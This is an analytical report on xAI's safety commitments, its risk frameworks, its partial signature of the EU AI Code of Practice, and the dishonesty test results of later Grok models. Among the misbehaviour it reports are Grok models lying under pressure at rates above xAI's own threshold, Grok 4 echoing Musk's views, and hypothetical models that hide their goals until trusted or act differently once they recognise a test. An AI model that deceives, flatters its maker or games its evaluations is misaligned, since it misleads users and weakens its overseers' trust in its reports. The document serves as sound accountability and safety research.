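# xAI's Seoul safety commitments and its partial signature of the EU Code of Practice

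## What xAI promised in Seoul, and its first year under the promise (May 2024 to July 2025)

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of large language models that many people know as a chatbot on the social network X. The company has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket maker, as The Decoder reports.

In May 2024 xAI and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign one of the three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which is also voluntary, and objected to the rest. The EU's AI Act binds xAI as a provider of AI models in the EU regardless of what it signs. The Seoul commitments leave each signatory to decide how much risk is too much, so xAI has also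 written its own limits, which are neither law nor part of any text it signed.

### What the signatories agreed to

The AI Seoul Summit met on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK and South Korea co-hosted it and announced the sixteen signatories on the opening day. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists xAI with its main American rivals (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and companies such as Zhipu.ai from China and Mistral AI from France. In it, Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the promises helped lay a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an addition to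 the list on 7 February 2025.

The commitments centre on the safety framework, a published document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

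Paragraphs I to V cover the first outcome, managing risk. Companies agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). They also agree to set thresholds, levels of risk or capability beyond which a model needs further safeguards before anyone may develop or release it (II). They will explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk below those thresholds (III), what they will do if a model reaches one (IV), and how they will keep improving at this (V). Paragraph VI, on accountability, covers internal governance: roles, responsibilities and enough resources. Paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency toward outsiders.

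Outsiders can check little of this. Nobody can tell from public documents whether a company invests enough in risk assessment or gives its safety staff enough resources. Four of the paragraphs are easier to check.

- **Paragraph II.** Companies set thresholds with input from trusted actors, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. They may define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or context, but a closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".
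- **Paragraph IV.** In the extreme case, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the strongest sentence in the text, and it depends entirely on paragraph II. Without a usable threshold, nobody can show that a company released a model above it.
- **Paragraph VII.** Companies report publicly on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may hold back what would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society, but they should still share the fuller version with trusted actors such as their home governments.
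- **Paragraph VIII.** Companies explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models' risks, their framework and their adherence to it. A company that consults nobody can comply by admitting it.

Outside the numbered paragraphs, the signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices. These include testing by internal and external "red teams", who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and public reporting of each model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Developers usually report this in a model card, also called a system card, a document published with the model that includes its test results. The Seoul text does not specifically require a model card or set a deadline for reporting after a release.

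The text provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty, and each company judges its own compliance. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the same announcement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that an early draft of the Paris summit's declaration promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments. In the final version, the governments merely "note" the commitments. The UK, which had secured them with South Korea nine months earlier, declined to sign the declaration, as did the United States. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely, which is only a slight exaggeration.

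### A draft on the day of the deadline

xAI did publish something in time for Paris. The document, which xAI (2025) titled *xAI Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, runs to eight pages, and its date has caused some confusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and tracks companies' safety frameworks, links to a copy whose file name gives 20 February 2025. An earlier copy has a file name of 10 February, the date that watchdogs took as the Seoul deadline. The earlier date is the right one for the draft's release. When xAI (2025) posted the 20 February copy, it kept the text as it was apart from one added exception: Grok could answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find, for instance by an internet search. Some press coverage has a different mistake. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, put the draft's release "in February at the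 AI Seoul Summit", which had taken place nine months earlier and on another continent from the February summit.

The draft covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI focused on requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. xAI planned to measure how close Grok came to helping with such harm by using public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It left the threshold for each benchmark as "X%", followed by an example value in brackets.

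| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit | Comparison score given by xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology lab skills | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best language model in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Proxies for hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing altered lab protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
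| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a lab protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| WMDP-Cyber | Proxies for hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model in 2024 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | Under 50% | None |

xAI's example limits would have constrained releases if the company had adopted them. On four of the six misuse benchmarks, existing models already scored above the example limit, so a new and more capable Grok could have passed only if its safeguards (trained refusals, filters on questions and answers) lowered its scores. xAI did not adopt the limits, and wrote that it intended to choose the benchmarks and set the misuse thresholds "in a future version".

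xAI gave less detail on loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, and conceded that its plans there were "not yet fully developed". It proposed measuring dishonesty with MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. The MASK dishonesty rate is the share of cases in which the second answer contradicts the first. xAI also proposed testing a model's "utility functions", or what it appears to value, by checking whether it favours outcomes that give it power or spread AIs like itself, and whether it would accept changes to its values. The limits for these tests were also placeholder letters with examples beside them.

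The draft was also narrow. xAI expected it to apply "to future models not currently in development", which excluded every Grok model then available and any model the company was training that February. Since xAI named no models, readers could not tell whether the draft covered Grok 4, released five months later. The Seoul commitments have no such exclusion and apply to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence.

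Another passage is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV. xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's benchmark results fall within the thresholds, then added that for some releases "the expected benefits may outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark". Its example was a model that has a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks but would help defenders more than attackers. This is partly defensible, because a benchmark is only a proxy for risk, and such a model might lower the total risk despite a bad score. But xAI's wording also covers other kinds of benefits, and the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks stay above the threshold made no exception for useful models. The closest xAI came to a stopping rule was to say that it would temporarily shut down a system already in use if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

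Paragraph VIII concerns outside involvement. xAI said that it would have qualified external red teams attack Grok's safeguards, and that it "may" give such teams or government agencies unredacted versions of documents it published. It named no outside party and did not say whether anyone had advised on the thresholds.

In March 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then public against nine common elements. METR found five of them in xAI's draft: capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), safeguards at deployment, a schedule for evaluations and a policy for updates. It did not find conditions for halting deployment, which eight other companies had, or for halting development, which seven had. The draft also lacked accountability and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities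 during testing. METR checked whether each element was present, not how strong it was, so xAI's thresholds counted even though they were left blank. Its reading on accountability seems a little harsh, since xAI did plan to assign a "risk owner" to each area and to let employees report non-compliance anonymously. The missing halting conditions matter most because they are the substance of paragraph IV.

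### Two deadlines

xAI published a document by the Seoul deadline, but not the safety framework it had promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, thought the draft insufficient. In a press release of 19 February 2025 about its Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The group found the thresholds vague at every company. The grades are one organisation's judgement, but the finding on xAI is easy to confirm from the draft itself. Paragraph II of the commitments requires companies to assess whether their thresholds have been breached, and nobody can do that for a threshold of "X%".

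xAI set the other deadline itself. In the draft, it planned to release an updated version "within three months" of 10 February, or by 10 May 2025. Three days after that date, following a post by The Midas Project, Wiggers reported that it had passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. Counted from the 20 February copy, the deadline would have been 20 May, which xAI also missed. The Midas Project also complained that xAI had not explained how it would identify and implement safeguards, which is the subject of paragraph III. This is mostly fair. xAI did list refusal training, filters and "circuit breakers" (a technique that interrupts a model's internal processing when it heads toward hazardous output), but only as things it "may potentially utilize".

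Later accounts sometimes confuse the two deadlines. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in The Midas Project's newsletter, described the full framework as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments". The Seoul deadline applied to all signatories, while the one xAI set for itself fell in May. xAI's full Risk Management Framework, which included actual thresholds, is dated 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025), a little over six months after the Seoul deadline and a little over three months after xAI's own.

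Many other signatories did less than xAI, which had published a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Little changed during 2025. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies, and the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve companies with one. Zhipu's status is disputed, because the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credits the company, under its newer name z.AI, with a published framework.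 The quality of these frameworks now matters beyond the Seoul commitments, because new legislation increasingly builds them into its reporting requirements (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

### Grok 4 arrives without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as one of the most capable models in the world. It published no model card. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noticed the absence the next day. A week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that earlier versions of Grok had also come out with no public account of safety testing, and that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would follow.

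Days before Grok 4's launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, for which xAI apologised. Safety researchers at competing companies then criticised xAI by name, which is unusual. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called the handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*. Barak said that without a card, it was unclear what safety training Grok 4 had received. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless". He acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said that they, unlike xAI, at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document their findings. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety teams at OpenAI, said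 that governments and the public deserve to know how companies handle such risks.

Barak and Marks work for xAI's competitors, as Barak acknowledged, and Hendrycks denied part of Marks's charge. He wrote on X that xAI had run "dangerous capability" evaluations on Grok 4, which test whether a model could help with things like weapons or cyberattacks, but he gave no results. The claim that xAI tested nothing is therefore unproven, while the claim that it documented nothing in public is correct. xAI did not respond to TechCrunch's request for comment, but it did explain two faults that users had found after the launch. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and came back with the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and aligned itself with that. xAI said that it had changed the model's standing instructions and posted the details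 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This was a form of transparency, but it covered only behaviour that users had already exposed, not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

xAI published Grok 4's model card weeks after releasing the model, but this did not plainly violate the wording of its Seoul promise to report capabilities and limitations, which has no deadline. Nolan noted that xAI had never joined the pledge several rivals made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports for all major new models. The delay is harder to reconcile with paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, which lets companies withhold information for reasons of safety or commercial secrecy, because xAI cited neither. For the first weeks after the release, the public had no test results, no thresholds to compare them with, and only a draft framework that might not have applied to Grok 4. Nor could xAI plausibly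 have argued that the model fell short of the frontier. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the company's models "push the frontier of AI capabilities".

Other signatories had also been late or selective. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google took months after unveiling Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a safety report. Google's delay led sixty British lawmakers to sign an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But both companies had a record of publishing such reports for their main models, and xAI had none. Its first was the card for Grok 4, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The card was dated 20 August 2025, the same day as the full framework and six weeks after the model's release.

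## Why xAI signed one chapter of the EU Code and not the other two (July 2025)

xAI still had no model card for Grok 4 when it had to decide about the Code. The European Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. On 31 July xAI announced on X that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. The choice is odder than it looks, because xAI took on the longest and most demanding chapter and stayed out of two short ones, whose underlying legal duties bind it anyway.

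### The law behind the Code

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Grok is one. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that provides such a model in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the text as amended up to July 2026, lists four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
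- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting "rights reservations", by which rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data;
- publish a training-content summary, a public description of the training data, on the AI Office's template.

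Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

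All this has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models, including Grok 4, comply. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*EU AI Act*, 2025). The AI Office has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The Act gives providers little detail on how to comply. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out that the Act obliges them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without specifying how. The Code fills that gap. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, with contributions from more than 1,400 stakeholders according to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following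 the Code, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) stresses that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code does not cover the training-content summary, so signing does not change that duty.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the Code, and their distribution is very uneven.

| Chapter | Duties it covers | Measures | xAI | Google | Meta |
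|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation for the AI Office and for companies building on the model (Article 53) | 3 | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Copyright | Copyright policy (Article 53) | 5 | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Safety and Security | Systemic risk (Article 55) | 32 | Signed | Signed | Not signed |

### What each chapter asks of a signatory

The Transparency chapter centres on a Model Documentation Form. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the form as covering licensing, architecture and size, intended uses, training methods, the sources and curation of the data, and the energy and computing power used. Signatories may record the same information in another format. They must have it ready when a model goes on the market, keep it current and store old versions for ten years. According to the Future of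 Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office must request the information intended for it and explain why it needs it. Companies that build on the model can ask for further information and should normally receive it within 14 days. The only information signatories must publish is a contact address.

The Copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, requires signatories to set out their copyright policy in a single document. Most of the detail concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data. A signatory's crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and must skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file where a website's owner can list pages that crawlers should not visit, and other widely adopted machine-readable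 opt-outs. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and to banning infringing uses in their terms of service. They must also give rightsholders a contact point and a complaints procedure, and handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

The Safety and Security chapter is much more demanding. Signatories must write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, and reassess it at least once a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must always consider four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers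 believe or do. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 covered the first three but did not treat manipulation as a separate risk.

For each of the four risks, signatories define "tiers", much like the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories then add a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. They may develop, sell or use the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own thresholds, but the Code requires it to justify them to a regulator, and a threshold of "X%" would not meet that requirement.

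The company puts the justification in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the model's standing instructions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

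Signatories must also involve independent outside evaluators in their tests or justify doing without them. After release, they must give such evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Some of these duties do not apply to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company may choose a reference model that was on the market before the Code came out, unless there are grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. xAI released Grok 4 one day before the Code. But the exemption probably does little for xAI's flagship models, because a successor qualifies only if its relevant capabilities have barely grown.

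The company must report any serious incident to which its model has contributed. Counting from when it learns of the model's involvement, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Nearly all of this information goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may not be able to tell whether xAI is keeping its commitments under this chapter.

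### Two sentences from xAI

*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, by Shah, quotes a two-sentence announcement from xAI. In the first sentence, xAI said it supported AI safety and intended to sign the Code's safety and security chapter. In the second, it acknowledged that the Act and the Code have a part that promotes safety, but called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It is unclear from the wording whether the "other parts" are in the Act, the Code or both.

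xAI named no article or measure, and gave no example, cost estimate or alternative wording. It did not mention the Transparency chapter at all. Shah asked whether it planned to sign the other two chapters and got no reply, although the request came outside business hours. Anyone who wants to assess the two objections therefore has to reconstruct the arguments, mostly from what xAI's competitors said that month.

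### Does the rest of the law harm innovation?

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced on 30 July that Google would sign the Code, but added that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Walker objected to "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets". The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that several smaller European developers, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused.

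There is a reasonable case for not signing the transparency chapter. A company that releases models as often as xAI must document each one, keep the records for ten years and answer business customers' questions on a deadline. The documentation describes design choices and data sources that competitors would like to see, and a leak could not be undone. Meeting these requirements still doesn't guarantee that the regulator or a court will find the company compliant.

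The Transparency chapter includes safeguards meant to address the concern about secrecy. The AI Office may request only what is strictly necessary for its tasks, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The Act itself protects trade secrets in the information providers give other companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page also says that following the Code involves less administrative burden and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. Some critics thought the chapter required too little. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* objects that signatories need not share their model documentation with the public.

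Google's complaints also do not explain xAI's choice well. The steps most likely to delay a release (the risk assessment, the framework and the model report) are all in the chapter that xAI signed, as are some of the most intrusive disclosures. Under that chapter, xAI must give the AI Office an account of each model's architecture, training method and data, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. Having accepted this, xAI protects little by refusing the Transparency chapter. It mainly avoids committing to provide information to companies that build on Grok, and Article 53 requires most of that information anyway.

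The objection is a weak reason for not signing, mainly because declining a chapter does nothing to reduce harm caused by the Act. xAI must still document its models, inform its business customers, have a copyright policy and publish training-content summaries. By not signing, it avoids only the modest requirements that the Transparency chapter adds to the law, such as the 14-day deadline and the ten-year retention period. The objection makes more sense as a call to change the law. Companies pressed for changes, but EU lawmakers kept the timetable for Article 53 when they amended the Act in 2026, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

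### Do the copyright provisions overreach?

The second objection is a better reason for xAI not to sign a chapter, because the Copyright chapter does cover matters that the Act leaves open. Article 53 requires a copyright policy and specifically mentions rights reservations, but not piracy websites, output filters or a complaints desk. The chapter also became stricter late in the drafting. The law firm Freshfields found that the final version replaced "best efforts" wording with unqualified commitments throughout. Latham & Watkins also sees a risk in the passage on paywalls, because treating a paywall as a protected "technological measure" could expose developers to more lawsuits under existing copyright law.

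Google and Meta, both larger rivals of xAI, had made similar complaints. Google warned of "departures from EU copyright law". Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign, citing legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported. Kaplan objected to the whole Code, not to its copyright provisions in particular. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* quotes his statement, which used the word "over-reach" two weeks before xAI did.

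The drafters answer in the chapter's opening recitals that the measures are a way to show that a company has a copyright policy, and that they do not change copyright law, which remains for the courts to interpret. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published works on behalf of rightsholders, likewise said that the Code "isn't new law". On this view, a filter against infringing outputs adds no obligation, because a policy for complying with copyright law would be incomplete if it ignored what the model produces. NEMO, the network of European museum organisations, says the duty matters to the cultural sector because developers have trained models on the sector's content without permission or payment. The Commission similarly argues that the training-content summary should help rightsholders judge whether a developer met the conditions for lawful data mining.

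The copyright chapter is narrower than the Act in one respect. Its commitments on rights reservations cover only data gathered by crawling the web, while the duty in Article 53 has no such restriction. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and does not lobby for publishers, criticised this limit in the third draft in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025), but the final text kept it.

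The most disputed question was whether EU copyright rules should govern training outside the EU, which matters a lot to an American company like xAI. Recital 106 of the Act calls for a copyright policy wherever the training happened. Early drafts of the Code referred to the recital, but the final version does not. Latham & Watkins read the omission as probably deliberate. If this was the overreach xAI had in mind, it was again objecting to the Act, since the drafters had already removed the point from the Code.

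xAI had a reasonable argument against some of the chapter's details, above all the firm commitments on paywalls and complaints, but a much weaker one against its core. Article 53 itself requires companies to detect and respect opt-outs using up-to-date technology, and robots.txt is the most familiar way to express an opt-out. Google had much the same reservations but signed without opting out of any measure, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes.

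### What a partial signature changes

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code and mentions xAI separately as the only company to have signed only one chapter. It says xAI must show that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements by "alternative adequate means", a phrase from Article 53. Meta must do the same for all of its duties.

Because xAI did not sign the other two chapters, it has to explain more about how it complies with the Act. The Commission expects a company outside the Code to report what measures it has taken and how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. xAI may therefore have to compare its own measures with those in the two chapters it rejected. It can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies. xAI bears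 the burden of proof, but Latham & Watkins point out that while the AI Office may look for comparable standards, the Code would no longer be voluntary if the Office insisted on the Code's own measures.

xAI gets the benefits of a signatory for systemic risk. The Commission will focus on whether xAI adheres to the chapter it signed, and said at the outset that it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation just after signing as a breach. It also takes commitments under the Code into account when setting fines. xAI can withdraw its signature at any time, but would then have to prove compliance by other means for Article 55 too.

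xAI's reasons for choosing this combination are open to interpretation. The most charitable explanation is xAI's own, that it cares about safety and thinks the rest of the Code is misguided. The Center for AI Safety notes that the Code formalises existing practices such as publishing safety frameworks, so signing the chapter committed xAI to work it had already promised in Seoul, though it had so far done little of that work in public.

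A more sceptical reading draws on Latham & Watkins, which said of signatories in general that, because companies can pick chapters, the Code may let them signal good intentions "without materially constraining their current practices". This reading fits the two chapters xAI avoided better than the one it signed. The Copyright chapter would have given rightsholders a formal channel for complaints about Grok, and the Transparency chapter would have given business customers a deadline to hold xAI to. The Safety and Security chapter gives neither group anything comparable, but it does require xAI to send the AI Office unredacted reports on its most capable models, which is a substantial commitment if xAI only wanted to signal good intentions.

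## xAI's thresholds, its releases and its rewritten framework (August 2025 to December 2026)

Three weeks after agreeing to sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter, xAI published its first complete safety framework, the Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025. xAI kept the two categories of risk from its February draft, malicious use and loss of control. It had left the thresholds in that draft as placeholders (xAI, 2025), but now set one numerical condition for release in each category and said that it planned to add others.

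### A limit on dangerous answers

To meet the misuse threshold, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI developed the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI also listed the steps in making a weapon that it wants to stop users from completing, such as getting around export controls, acquiring dangerous pathogens or growing them in animal cells. Automated filters check conversations for these topics and block the answer.

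Unlike "X%", this is a usable threshold, but only xAI can check it, because the queries are private. That is reasonable, since a public list could help attackers. A bigger problem, which AI Lab Watch noticed, is that xAI did not specify whether the limit applies when users try to trick the model. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI's filter missed 3% of direct biology queries and, after rounding, none of the chemistry ones, which is under the 5% limit. When the prompts included an attack on the safeguards, the filter missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry ones, far over the limit. The model itself may have refused some of the queries that got past the filter, but xAI reported no combined rate and did not mention the threshold.

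xAI set no number for cyberattacks. It cited independent tests in which its models fell short of a human professional, and relied on training them to refuse. It did not name the testers. According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of the Grok 4 model card credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but xAI deleted the reference a day or two later without announcing the change.

### A limit on lying

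For loss of control, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, the 1,000-question test of lying under pressure that it had proposed in the draft. In an example from AI Lab Watch, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally in a separate conversation.

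An answer counts as a lie only if the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasions and refusals therefore don't raise the dishonesty rate, and a model can pass without often being honest. AI Lab Watch gives the example of Grok 2, which lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and did neither in the remaining 23%, for instance by evading the question.

AI Lab Watch mainly objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. The worst case is a model with its own goals that behaves well until people trust it, and such a model could get a perfect score. MASK instead measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which is closer to obedience. AI Lab Watch also thinks a 50% limit would be far too lenient even if the test were relevant. A commenter on the post added that current models know they are not zoo employees and would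 recognise the test.

xAI's case for MASK was that a tendency to deceive may raise the overall risk. It conceded that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. AI Lab Watch agrees that no existing benchmark gives much evidence against catastrophic misalignment. But if so, passing this one is weak evidence of safety, and xAI had no other numerical threshold for loss of control.

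### Over the limit within a week

Six days after the date on its framework, xAI had a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). Under the plain wording of the framework, xAI should not have deployed the model.

xAI did not mention the threshold in the card. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for "agentic coding", in which a model edits files and runs commands to complete a task, and few people would use it as a general assistant. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater in agentic use. This seems right. A model that can run commands has more ways to do harm than one that only talks, and a coding agent that lies about its work is harder to supervise. xAI had also written, in the same card, that it ran the MASK test because people could use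 the model for general chat. It then dismissed the result because it did not expect many of them to.

xAI had a better argument in the model's limited abilities. Grok Code Fast 1 did worse than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability that xAI measured, so its lies could probably do less damage. But the threshold contained no exception for weak models or for coding models, as AI Lab Watch pointed out.

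In the August framework, xAI had also kept the draft's escape clause, under which "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies. xAI did not invoke the clause for Grok Code Fast 1, so the release broke the threshold. The clause could cover a coding model if read generously, but xAI argued that the risk was low, not that the benefits were greater. The framework's example was also much narrower than this release. It was again a model that helps cyber defenders more than attackers, released to "certain trusted parties", whereas xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 to customers through partners and its business API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model.

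### The results for later models

Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit a few weeks after Grok Code Fast 1, the best-known case. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rate without reasoning to 54%, still over the limit. xAI wrote that it had left such an instruction out of the deployed model's system prompt (its standing instructions), although xAI wrote in its framework that it uses the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive. It advised developers who needed a truthful model to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

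| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
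| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (regraded test) | Threshold dropped |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90% (regraded test) | Threshold dropped |

Gallagher mistakenly gives 49% as Grok 4.1's "honesty rate", but the card gives it as the dishonesty rate. The model passed by a margin within the normal sampling error for 1,000 questions, which is about three percentage points in either direction. It also lied more often than Grok 4, even though xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying.

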